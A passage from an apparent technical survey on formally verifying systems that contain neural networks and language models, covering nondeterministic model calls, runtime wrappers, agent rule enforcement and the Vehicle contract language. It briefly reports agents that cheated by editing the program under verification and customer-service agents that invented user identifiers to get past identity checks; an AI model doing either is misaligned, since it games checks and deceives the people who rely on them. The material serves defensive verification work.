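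The exchange can lose information. Suppose the network can output only move 1 or move 7. If Crab can store only a single range, it must record "1 to 7", which includes five moves that the network never outputs, and one of these may cause a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore chose a representation that allows several separate ranges.

The test program, Racetrack, has about 400 lines of C code and moves a vehicle across a grid with obstacles. A network with 14 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer chooses the acceleration. To make the task harder, the program sometimes replaces the chosen acceleration with zero, except near obstacles. The analysis checks whether the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 steps without crashing, and it runs separately for each starting cell.

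When Crab assumed the network could return anything, it couldn't prove the property for any starting cell, or even that the vehicle avoids a crash. With the network analyser DeepSymbol and well-trained networks, it proved the property for 216 of the 233 starting cells on the smallest map, and for 455 and 499 cells on the other two. The average time per cell was between 12 and 19 minutes. The network analyser Eran gave similar results.

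Christakis and colleagues tried 26 variants of the program. They proved fewer cells when the network was less well trained or there was more noise. One variant allowed any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 25%, and the three numbers dropped to 170, 109 and 195. Another called the network up to three more times per move to look ahead for crashes, and the average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 107.

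The two-way analysis can avoid the kind of false alarm that the car's contract caused in the previous section. The network with k = 6 breaks the contract only at readings that never occur on a drive from the usual start. An analysis that follows the car from that start could exclude those readings if its sets are precise enough. However, the analysis uses the network's weights throughout, so engineers have to repeat all of it after each retraining, not just a contract check.

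## When the same input can give different outputs

Declaring a component as an uninterpreted function assumes that equal inputs give equal outputs (congruence) and that every input gives some output of the declared type (totality). These assumptions normally hold for a small controller with fixed weights, but a language model behind a web service often violates both.

Suppose a program asks a language model whether an action *a* is allowed. It asks twice, once to write the answer to a log and once to decide whether a gate lets the action through. Auditors will rely on the log, so the engineer wants to prove that the log and the gate always agree. With one symbol for the model, the query is:

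```
log  = judge(a)
gate = judge(a)
log ≠ gate
```

Congruence closure puts *log* and *gate* in the same class, and the solver returns "unsat". But a model that samples its answers is not a function of *a*. If each call independently returns "allow" 90% of the time, the two answers differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, and the log can record a refusal for an action that went ahead. The solver assumes congruence automatically, so if congruence doesn't hold, it can prove a property that the real system violates, as well as raise false alarms.

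In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times with different combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. One request for a copyrighted passage led to 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so two of those replies picked at random have different labels 64% of the time.

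### Numbering the calls

The simplest repair is to give the function a second argument, the number of the call:

```
log  = judge(a, 1)
gate = judge(a, 2)
log ≠ gate
```

The two applications now have different arguments, so congruence doesn't apply. The solver returns "sat" with a table such as this:

```
judge = [(a, 1) -> deny, (a, 2) -> allow, else -> deny]
```

This counterexample describes a real fault in the program. The engineer can fix it by calling the model once and using the stored answer for both *log* and *gate*. Both then equal judge(a, 1), and the solver proves that they agree, whatever the model returns. Each call needs its own number, including calls in loops and retries, because two calls with the same number and the same input would again be forced to return the same output.

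The car's safety proof doesn't need congruence, because each step of the induction applies *f* only once. The proof also works with f(s', s, i) if the contract holds for every *i*. The controller could choose its outputs at random, as long as each one met the contract.

Proofs that compare two calls are more fragile. With numbered calls, the earlier proof that two versions of the rescaling code produce the same steering still works if both versions call the network in the same order, because each call then matches the call with the same number in the other version. If the new version makes an extra call at the start, all the later numbers shift and the solver raises a false alarm. Refinement by running the network also fails with a sampled model, because an "unsat" result would cover only the outputs recorded during those runs.

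### Other repairs

An engineer can also replace each call with a fresh variable that may take any value. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) does this for an AI agent, using an SMT query that lets the language model emit anything at each step of a session up to a fixed length. Within a single program, fresh values and numbered calls allow the same behaviors. But fresh values don't link the calls in one version of a program to the matching calls in another, so the solver could not prove even that a program behaves like an exact copy of itself.

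A third option is a relation, may(*a*, *r*), which is true if *r* is a possible output for input *a*. The perception contracts described earlier work this way. With a relation, the engineer can state that some inputs have only one possible output. As with any contract, the constraints must allow at least one output for every input.

If the variation comes from memory, the engineer can make the memory an argument, as in judge(a, h), where *h* is the conversation so far. On the second call, *h* already contains the first question and its answer, so the histories differ and the solver finds the mismatch. But if the program starts a new conversation for each question, the histories are equal, and the solver again "proves" that the log and the gate match. To cover sampling as well, the engineer must also make the random number an argument. *Heads or Tails* (2025) models a language model this way,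 using a deterministic sampling function that takes the probabilities of the possible next tokens and a random number between 0 and 1.

| How the query represents a call | Same question twice in one run | Two versions of a program |
|---|---|---|
| judge(a) | answers must be equal | answers match |
| judge(a, i) | answers may differ | answers match if the call numbers do |
| fresh value | answers may differ | answers may differ |
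| may(a, r) | answers may differ within one set | answers may differ within one set |
| judge(a, h) | equal only if the histories are equal | answers match if the histories do |

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the intended source of variation. A language model calculates a score for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature *T*, it picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/T). If "allow" scores one point more than "deny" and nothing else is likely, the model picks "allow" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at 0.25. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

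Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably restore congruence. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of the requests still received different labels at that setting, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent single-token prompts, three times each, to 131 commercial services at temperature 0. On 78% of the services, at least one prompt gave more than one answer.

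Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the graphics processor's programs, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. As the earlier example with 2²⁴ showed, the order can change the rounded result. The change is usually tiny, but it can alter which token the model picks when two have almost the same score.

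Thinking Machines points out that the usual kernels for running a language model don't depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, which had been a popular explanation for the differing outputs. It also points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. The server's output is therefore a function of the whole batch, so congruence holds for the batch but not for an individual user, who controls only one of the requests.

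To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

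Other users' requests can affect more than rounding in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of subnetworks can depend on what else is in the batch.

The model can also change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not tell a new model from a change in the provider's hardware or software, but either can alter the answers. In the 2026 study, 8 of 53 services changed persistently within 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters began going to a different model with 14 billion. A numbered function allows for such a change, because the values of judge(a,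 1) and judge(a, 500) can be unrelated. Checking a contract on the old model gives the engineer no evidence that the new one satisfies it.

### Making inference deterministic

Instead of weakening the proof, an engineer can try to make the model behave like a function, but this slows it down. In a test by Thinking Machines with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fixed-order kernels. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a single request that needs determinism can slow down all the others. A server's throughput for 11 requests fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them required determinism.

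Their alternative generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction, but the system has to catch every wrong token because the rest of the text usually diverges soon after one.

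Fixed-order kernels also don't remove every source of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used inference systems, vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical results in all 784 comparisons. On a Gemma model, its results differed in all 90 comparisons in which the server split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes.

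Vosti, their own system, comes with a proof of determinism that itself uses uninterpreted functions. Each operation on the graphics processor becomes a symbol f_K, which stands for the operation's result on one request alone. The proof has two parts:

```
kernels:   for request x in any batch, the operation returns f_K(x)
engine:    if every operation returns f_K(x), a request's results
           depend only on its own tokens, not on scheduling or caching
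```

The program verifier Verus checks the second part without relying on the arithmetic inside f_K. For the first part, a separate tool uses Z3 to show that the operation performs the same calculations in the same order in every batch. Qin and colleagues therefore prove congruence for a single request instead of assuming it, though they still have to trust the compiler, the hardware and the translation between the two parts. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched to the last bit.

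The guarantee applies to a fixed model on a fixed configuration, when both requests start with the same random state. Under those conditions, the engineer could correctly use judge(a) for both the log and the gate. With different random states the two answers can differ, and a model update creates a new function. Determinism also doesn't make the answers right, since a system that always returns zeros is deterministic, as Qin and colleagues note.

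### When no usable answer arrives

The second assumption, totality, fails when a request times out, when the model refuses to answer, or when its text doesn't have the expected format. Suppose the engineer declares that *judge* returns either "allow" or "deny", and the program sets the gate like this:

```
if reply = allow   then gate' = open
if reply = deny    then gate' = closed
otherwise          gate' = gate
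```

The engineer wants to prove that the gate is open only if the model has just answered "allow". If the encoding permits only two replies, the third line never applies, and the solver proves the claim. In the real system, if a request times out just after an allowed action, the gate stays open for an action that nobody approved.

The fix is to add a third value, "error", to the output type and to translate every timeout, refusal and malformed reply into it. The solver then finds the fault, which occurs when the gate is already open and the reply is an error. If the program closes the gate on an error, the proof succeeds again, and it now applies to the system that actually runs.

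Numerical networks have a similar problem. Floating-point arithmetic includes a special value called NaN, for "not a number", which results from operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity. NaN is not a real number, so a query over the reals excludes it. A runtime test can also miss it, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A deviation of at least 1.25 or at most −1.25 violates the car's contract, but a program that tests for these two conditions would find no violation if the network returned NaN. The engineer should instead test whether the output meets the contract and treat every other result as an error. Even Vosti's proof assumes that certain values inside the model are finite, which the system doesn't check while running.

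### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) develops the idea of numbered calls into LLMbda, a complete programming language for AI agents. An LLMbda program can send a message to a language model, receive a reply, run code from the reply, and copy or clear the conversation. The language's definition, its interpreter and the proofs about it are all written in the theorem prover Lean.

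The interpreter receives the language model as an argument, an oracle *o* that takes a call number and a conversation:

```
o(i, c) = the reply to call number i, if the conversation so far is c
```

The oracle o takes both a call number and a conversation because a program can copy a conversation and ask the same question in each copy. If o took only the conversation, the two answers would have to be equal. With the call number, o(0, c) and o(1, c) can differ. When the interpreter runs, the oracle sends each conversation to a real model over the internet. In the proofs, it is an arbitrary fixed function, so a theorem that holds for every such function covers any sequence of replies. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses an oracle in the same way to prove that a system of agents follows its safety rules under arbitrary replies and scheduling.

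Some claims also concern probabilities. The main theorem about LLMbda is that secret inputs don't influence public outputs. Because the replies are random, Garby and colleagues have to compare the distributions of public outputs from two inputs that differ only in their secrets. If every run finishes, the two distributions are equal. Otherwise, they can differ by at most the average probability that a run fails to finish. If that probability is 2% for both inputs, the probability of any public outcome can differ by at most 2 percentage points between them.

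Garby and colleagues connect such claims to the interpreter by putting a probability distribution on the oracles. They draw a reply independently for each pair of call number and conversation, using the model's probabilities, and then run the interpreter, which is deterministic once the oracle is fixed. They prove that the results have exactly the distribution that the language's definition specifies. If a model allows the action 90% of the time, o(0, c) and o(1, c) differ with probability 18%, as in the calculation for the log and the gate.

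The language also handles missing answers explicitly. A reply that the interpreter can parse comes back as a pair containing "true" and the value, and any other reply comes back as "false" and an error message. A failed network request produces error text rather than no reply. This matters because the theorem about distributions requires the probabilities of all possible replies to add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that these probabilities depend only on the conversation. A provider that replaces the model halfway through a run violates this assumption, and the figure of 18% may then be wrong. The repaired program queries the model once and stores the answer, so its log and gate agree whatever the probabilities are. This holds for every oracle, including one whose replies come from a different model after the tenth call.

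## Enforcing the contract while the system runs

An engineer can also enforce a contract without proving anything about the trained network. The software tests each output as the network produces it, and replaces any output that violates the contract with the output of a simple fallback function. For the car, with x for the new sensor reading and y for the previous one, this takes three lines:

```
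r = f(x, y)
if |r + 2x - y| < 1.25   then return r
otherwise                return y - 2x
```

The fallback, y − 2x, is the hand-built controller, which always returns the midpoint of the range the contract allows. Below, wrap(*f*) stands for these three lines with the network *f* inside them.

### Why the wrapped network always meets the contract

The code can return an output in only two ways. If it returns r, the test has just confirmed that r meets the postcondition. If it returns y − 2x, the deviation is zero, which is less than 1.25. Neither case depends on what *f* computes, so the same argument works for any postcondition that the software can test and any fallback *g*:

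```
if contract(g)  then  for every f:  contract(wrap(f))
```

The induction proved the car safe with every function that meets the contract, and wrap(*f*) is such a function. Therefore:

```
for every f:  Φ(W(S(wrap(f))))
```

The engineer no longer has to prove contract(N), and the result still holds after someone retrains or replaces the network.

An SMT solver can confirm the theorem for the car with *f* as an uninterpreted function and no assumption about it ("ite" means if-then-else):

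```
(declare-fun f (Real Real) Real)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(define-fun r () Real (f x y))
(define-fun out () Real
  (ite (< (- 1.25) (+ r (* 2.0 x) (- y)) 1.25)
       r
       (- y (* 2.0 x))))
(assert (not (< (- 1.25) (+ out (* 2.0 x) (- y)) 1.25)))
(check-sat)   ; unsat
```

The code must call the network only once and store the answer. If it called *f* once for the test and again for the output, a model that samples its answers could pass the test and then return a different answer. The solver finds this mistake only if the query numbers the calls.

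### The wrapped car

For the readings 3.25 and 3, the flawed network with k = 6 outputs −2, which fails the test, so the car uses 3 − 6.5 = −3.5 instead. The controller that always returns 100 fails the test for every pair of readings the contract covers, since the contract never allows an output of 11 or more. Its wrapped version always returns y − 2x, so the car drives as it would with the hand-built controller. An output of NaN also fails the test.

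Testing outputs also avoids a weakness of neural network verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on the deployed computer than in the verifier's arithmetic. The wrapper tests the number the car's computer actually produced, so it catches a violation even if the verifier's arithmetic would give a different output. Only the few operations in the test and the fallback can still introduce rounding errors, which an engineer can allow for by lowering the limit slightly, for example to 1.24.

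Control engineers have long used the Simplex architecture to pair an untrusted, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. The high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches between the two. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) reports that Phan and colleagues later used a neural network as the high-performance controller.

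A Simplex monitor usually checks the state of the system and switches controllers when the state nears the edge of a safe region. The car's wrapper tests the output instead. This has the same effect because the contract came from the invariant, so any output that passes the test keeps the car inside the invariant, even with the worst sensor errors.

### When engineers can use a wrapper

The software must be able to evaluate the postcondition from what it observes. The car's test needs only two readings and one output. But no wrapper can enforce the pedestrian contract described earlier, because nobody can write down its precondition.

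A Lipschitz bound compares two calls, so a single output cannot violate it. To enforce such a contract, the wrapper has to store earlier inputs and outputs. Each stored pair limits the new output to a range. These ranges always overlap, because any finite table that respects the bound extends to a complete function that also respects it. The wrapper can therefore always find an allowed output, but its table grows with every new input.

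The observations must also be accurate enough. If the sensor error can reach 0.5 instead of 0.25, a controller that adds almost 1.25 to y − 2x still passes every test. Certain sensor errors and one gust of wind can then take the car to almost 3.75, well off the road.

Deliberately falsified readings are worse than random errors because an attacker can choose them to mislead the monitor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers an attacker who controls *q* of the monitor's measurement channels. If the measurements are otherwise noise-free, a monitor that intervenes only when the state has left a set region can guarantee safety exactly when the quantity that determines safety can be computed without any 2*q* of the channels, whichever ones are removed. With three position sensors, one of them falsified, the car can use the middle reading. With two sensors that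 read 0 and 4, it cannot determine which is correct. Digital signatures do not solve this, because they establish where a reading came from but not whether it is true.

A safe fallback must exist too. It can be much less capable than the network, an asymmetry that Zheng and colleagues call fundamental to Simplex. Full braking can serve as the fallback in the cruise-control envelope of Teuber and colleagues, because it is always permitted there. An aircraft has no equally simple safe action. No fallback can meet an unrealisable contract, so a proof that the fallback meets the contract also rules out the problem of unrealisable contracts described earlier.

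Some systems let a second neural network, called a certificate, judge whether an action is safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that this check guarantees nothing unless someone verifies the certificate.

The test and the fallback have to finish before the system needs an answer. The car's test takes a few additions and comparisons. In the mobile networks that Al-Eryani studies, a complete control cycle lasts between 10 milliseconds and a second. If the neural network takes too long, a timer outside it must trigger the fallback.

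Finally, every output has to go through the wrapper. If one branch of the program sends the network's raw output to the steering, the theorem doesn't cover that branch.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem does not show that the system is useful. A cruise control whose network always fails the test brakes as hard as it can at every decision, so it never hits the car in front but is unusable. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the fallback runs and how well the system does its job. The wrapper finds bad outputs only when they occur, whereas a neural network verifier can find them before the car is on the road, in time to retrain the network.

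### Wrapping a language model

The wrapper theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so it holds even for language models, which are far too large for neural network verifiers. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, which are programs that call language models and act on the replies. A language model writes the agent's program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call other models only through wrappers. Each wrapper queries its model up to a fixed number of times, and after each failure it reports to the model which conditions the answer violated. If every answer fails, the wrapper runs a fallback that Dafny has verified.

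In one task, the agent adds annotations to a program so that Dafny can prove it correct. Agents in earlier work had cheated by changing the program itself. The contract therefore requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which always meets the contract.

Another task is to find a formula from noisy data. The user knows that the formula is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. The agent's program is:

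```
a = wrapped network, between 1 and 1.5
d = wrapped network, between 0.5 and 0.8
return a * x^d
```

If a network's output is outside its range, the fallback replaces it with the nearest endpoint. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least √x. Since *a* is at least 1, the result meets both conditions whatever the weights of the two networks. Dafny treats the power function as uninterpreted, with axioms for how its value changes with the exponent.

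The proof then holds whatever weights training produces. Here, training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which closely match the true formula, √(1.23x).

The agents never violated their specifications across four kinds of task. They produced programs that Dafny could verify for 97.0% of a set of annotation problems, against 86.9% for the best earlier system. The guarantee depends on the axioms and the library functions' contracts, which SEVerA assumes are correct.

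An agent that always used the fallback would return every program without new annotations, which meets the contract but doesn't help with the task. Where Banerjee and colleagues have access to a model's weights, they therefore also train it to pass the tests more often.

Many useful requirements for agents have no exact test. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses and calls software tools. Its code guarantees that it never calls a tool with a missing argument. Whether it has chosen the right tool depends on meaning, so the developers measure this on test cases. The system doesn't need a proved fallback for every step, but it may have to stop with an error when retries and alternatives fail.

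### Treating the model as an adversary

Another approach limits what the model can do, whatever it writes. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Alfredo Metere applies it to his own framework, enclawed. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, with a list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files in a certain folder. Metere treats the language model as an adversary that can request any action at any time. The model can act only through a dispatcher, code that refuses every request outside the list. A separate analysis checks that the scripts also stay within the list.

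A third method uses an SMT solver to search all sequences of requests up to a fixed length, typically about 100 requests, for any that leave the system having changed something without a matching approved entry in its log. In Metere's example, Z3 finds no violation within 100 requests. For longer sessions, the framework relies on a check made while the system runs.

The published software does not include an SMT solver by default. Instead, it lists the possible sequences one by one, which Metere considers feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight requests. With the three capabilities in the example, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of 100 requests, far too many to list. By default, the software also analyses scripts by searching for text patterns instead of using a full program analyser. A proof for the default version would have to show that these patterns catch every relevant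 operation.

The main theorem is also slightly too strong. Metere defines containment so that even a refused request for an unlisted capability counts as a violation, but no dispatcher can stop a model from making such a request. The argument supports the more useful claim that the system never carries out an unlisted action. Even with that guarantee, the model can reveal confidential information in an ordinary message, and a person can approve a harmful action that is on the list.

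### Which properties of agents researchers prove

Most proofs about agents concern the order of actions and the structure of the program. Suppose a customer-service agent must check a customer's identity before it issues a refund. The program can enforce this with one variable:

```
at the start:                      checked = false
after a successful identity check: checked = true
if the model requests a refund and checked = false:
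    ask for identification instead
```

With the model as an uninterpreted function that can request anything, a solver can prove by induction that every refund follows an identity check.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, several of which verify or enforce rules of this kind. AgentVerify represents the language model as an arbitrary source of requests inside a state machine, and checks rules about memory, tool use and the points where a person must approve an action. AgentProof analyses the graph of steps an agent can follow. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval.

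Other systems intervene during a run. AgentSpec checks each rule in milliseconds. Agent-C uses an SMT solver while the language model is writing, so the model can produce only tool calls that follow the rules. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Blocking actions does not always work this well. In another study of customer-service agents, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. The models tried workarounds, and some invented user identifiers to pass identity checks. The proof about refunds would not prevent this, because it shows only that a check took place. Agent-C may do better because it makes the model choose a permitted action instead of only refusing the forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence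 for the poor result as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

They also found that runtime monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short sequences of actions. And a monitor can enforce a rule only as written. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its outputs were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

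### How well existing agents check their model calls

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. To judge whether the checks on these calls were adequate, they needed a standard that did not come from the code. They had one AI agent describe what each call has to achieve. A second agent, which never saw the code, derived the necessary conditions from that description. A third listed the conditions that the code enforces, without seeing the second agent's list, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed all or a sample of the results from each step, making 17,428 judgments in total.

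| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Places with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Expected conditions that the code does not fully meet | 63% of 2,699 |
| Expected conditions on the model's reply that the code does not fully meet | 72% |
| Places that meet their whole expected contract | 26 of 492, or 5.3% |

Almost half (48%) of the replies' contents determine what the program does next or run as code. The places that produce them met their whole contract in 5.8% of cases, about as rarely as the other places.

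Many of the 1,697 gaps violate one of the requirements for a wrapper. In 253 cases the program accepted the content of a reply without testing it, and in 249 it tested only part of the format. In 146 cases the program replaced an invalid reply with a default that did not meet the contract either. In 101 cases it checked replies on its main path but not on another. Developers also often rely on the model to follow instructions. No code enforced 67% of the conditions that they put into the request to the model, although code could have checked 268 of these.

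The 5.3% figure adds little to the 63%, though it sounds more dramatic. A typical task that a program gives to a model has four expected conditions. If the code met each one independently with a probability of 37%, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time.

The expected contracts also depend on judgment, so other analysts might have chosen somewhat different conditions. The first agent had to read the code to write its descriptions, so details of the code could have influenced the expected contracts. Reviewers who had not seen the code flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, but excluding them changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point.

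Most gaps had no security consequences. Weng and colleagues judged 290 of them technically exploitable and traced the ones that mattered back to 60 underlying faults. They could trigger 38 of these faults in tests. For all 38, changing the code to enforce the missing condition stopped the original attack, and in 23 cases it left no other way to exploit the fault. To fully fix some of the other 15, the code would have had to judge what a reply meant, which a simple test cannot do.

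## Joining the two proofs, and the assumptions that remain

An engineer who doesn't wrap the network has two proofs from different tools, one about the system and one about the trained network. Together, these proofs can establish the real system's safety only if both tools used the same contract.

Each tool has its own input language, so engineers usually write the contract separately for the prover, the verifier and the program that trains the network. Daggitt and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that only an informal judgement then connects the three versions. In 2026 they knew of only one earlier attempt at this kind of decomposition, the cruise-control proof of Teuber and colleagues, which joined its two halves with pen and paper.

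### Two correct proofs and a car off the road

The versions can differ in units, input scaling, input order or number type. For the car, scaling mistakes are easy to make because the contract concerns sensor readings in metres, but the software rescales each reading from [−4, 4] to [0, 1] before the network receives it.

Suppose an engineer copies the contract into the verifier and forgets the rescaling. The verifier then checks the condition "within 1.25 of the second input minus twice the first" on the network's own inputs, from −3.25 to 3.25. A network that returns exactly the second input minus twice the first passes with the largest possible margin. The system proof, which uses metres, succeeds as well. But in the car this network receives numbers between 0 and 1, and this is what happens with no wind and a perfect sensor:

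| Step | Position p | Network's inputs (new, previous) | Output | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.44, 0.50 | −0.38 | −0.88 |
| 3 | −1.38 | 0.33, 0.44 | −0.22 | −1.09 |
| 4 | −2.47 | 0.19, 0.33 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| 5 | −3.62 | – | – | – |

The car leaves the road at the fifth step in still air, although neither tool made a mistake.

Swapping the two readings is even harder to notice, because both are real numbers in the same range and a type checker cannot detect the swap. With the readings 1.25 and 0 from the earlier example, the swap would make the hand-built controller push the car further from the centre instead of back towards it.

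Number types can differ too. The theorem prover Agda has no standard real numbers, so Daggitt and colleagues use fractions instead. They argue that this is sound as long as the network contains no operations like the hyperbolic tangent, which can turn a fraction into an irrational number. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which differ from both real numbers and fractions.

### The embedding gap

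To state the contract correctly for the verifier, the engineer has to translate it. With a' and a for the rescaled new and previous readings, s' = 8a' − 4 and s = 8a − 4. Substituting these gives:

```
in metres:
  if    -3.25 <= s', s <= 3.25
  then  -1.25 < f(s', s) + 2s' - s < 1.25

on the network's own inputs:
  if    0.09375 <= a', a <= 0.90625
  then  2.75 < output + 16a' - 8a < 5.25
```

The verifier needs the second version, but an expert on steering would not recognise it. Its numbers have no units, and nothing in the formula indicates where the edge of the road is.

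Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical method to prove that a condition on the network's inputs and outputs implies the intended condition on physical quantities. Neural network verifiers are not designed to reason about arbitrary code around the network. A theorem prover can reason about such code, but its user would have to write the translated condition by hand. This takes a few lines of algebra for the car, but a network that processes images can have tens of thousands of inputs.

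### One specification for three tools

Vehicle, the contract language of Daggitt and colleagues, addresses the gap by having the engineer write the contract once, in metres, together with the rescaling function. A compiler then translates this specification for each of the three tools.

For training, it produces a loss function that measures how badly the network violates the contract. One common translation turns the condition "a ≤ b" into max(0, a − b), which is zero when the condition holds. If a controller returns 100 when both readings are 0, the loss for those readings is 98.75, the amount by which the deviation exceeds its limit of 1.25. Training lowers this loss and so reduces violations, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain.

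For the verifier Marabou, the compiler performs the substitution above and produces two queries. One searches for an input that makes output + 16a' − 8a at most 2.75, and the other for an input that makes it at least 5.25. The network meets the contract if neither query has a solution. If Marabou finds one, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so the engineer gets a counterexample in terms of the car's position. Vehicle can't check more than Marabou can, so the compiler rejects any specification that multiplies two unknowns or mixes "for all" with "there exists", and reports which part caused the problem.

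For the theorem prover, the compiler produces a file that declares the network as a function. A proof can apply this function to inputs and use the contract, but it can't access the weights.

Unlike the other two, this third translation has to distinguish between a condition that the prover can compute, such as "x ≤ 0", and a statement that needs a proof, such as "the contract holds for all readings". Theorem provers such as Agda and Rocq make this distinction, but Vehicle's specification language doesn't, because many machine-learning engineers have never encountered it. The compiler therefore infers from context which kind each expression must be. The condition in an if-statement must be computable, while a "for all" about the network must be a statement, since the prover can't run the verifier.

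### Tying the theorem to one file

The exported file contains no weights, so the prover would accept the same proof after someone retrained the network. To prevent this, Vehicle stores the verifier's result together with a hash of the network file. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. When the prover checks the proof, it calls Vehicle to check that the contract still holds. Vehicle recomputes the hash, and if the file has changed, the proof fails.

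The stored result also saves time. Someone working in Agda may recheck a file several times a minute, and they could not work this way if Marabou ran each time.

Daggitt and colleagues have connected Vehicle to four theorem provers and proved the car's safety in all of them, but only two use the stored hash:

| Prover | How the contract enters the proof | Numbers | Rejects the proof if the network file changes |
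|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | a call to Vehicle | fractions | yes |
| Rocq | an axiom | real numbers | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | an assumption of a named context | real numbers | no |
| Imandra | an axiom | real numbers | no |

In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the engineer has to remember to run the verifier again after each retraining.

Adding a prover takes little work compared with building the rest of the system. The code that translates specifications for each prover is less than 1,000 lines long, while the code that connects to training programs and verifiers is about 64,000 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues therefore argue against building the same machinery separately inside each prover.

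### A proof about drug doses

The car moves in discrete steps, and its proof needs only linear arithmetic. The drug-delivery system in the 2026 paper is a harder test because the amount of drug in a patient changes continuously. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the theorem states that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

After a dose *D*, the concentration it causes first rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it:

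```
C(D, t) = D * ka / (V * (ka - ke)) * (e^(-ke*t) - e^(-ka*t))
peak at  t = ln(ka/ke) / (ka - ke)
```

Here V is the volume of blood, and ka and ke are the rates of absorption and elimination. The contract requires the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay within the limit. The proof is by induction on the number of doses:

1. The device never gives a dose before the previous one has peaked, so at each dosing time the contributions of all earlier doses are falling.
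2. From then on, those contributions together never exceed the concentration at the moment of dosing.
3. The new dose never contributes more than its peak.
4. By the contract, the two together stay within the limit until the next dose.

The contract is linear in the dose once the rates are fixed. With the rates in the paper's example command, ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, the peak is about 0.32 × D/V. The formula for the coefficient contains a logarithm and exponentials, which Marabou can't handle, so the specification uses fractions slightly above and below the exact values. Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. The whole Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

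The Rocq proof holds for any positive rates that differ from each other, but Marabou checks the network for particular rates, so a patient with other rates needs a new check. The model also treats the whole body as a single volume of blood, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge is simpler than other models in pharmacology.

### A larger trusted base

The trusted base of a theorem is the set of programs that must work correctly for the theorem to be reliable. For an ordinary proof in Rocq or Isabelle/HOL, this is mainly the small kernel that checks each step. Vehicle adds its own compiler and the neural network verifier to this base.

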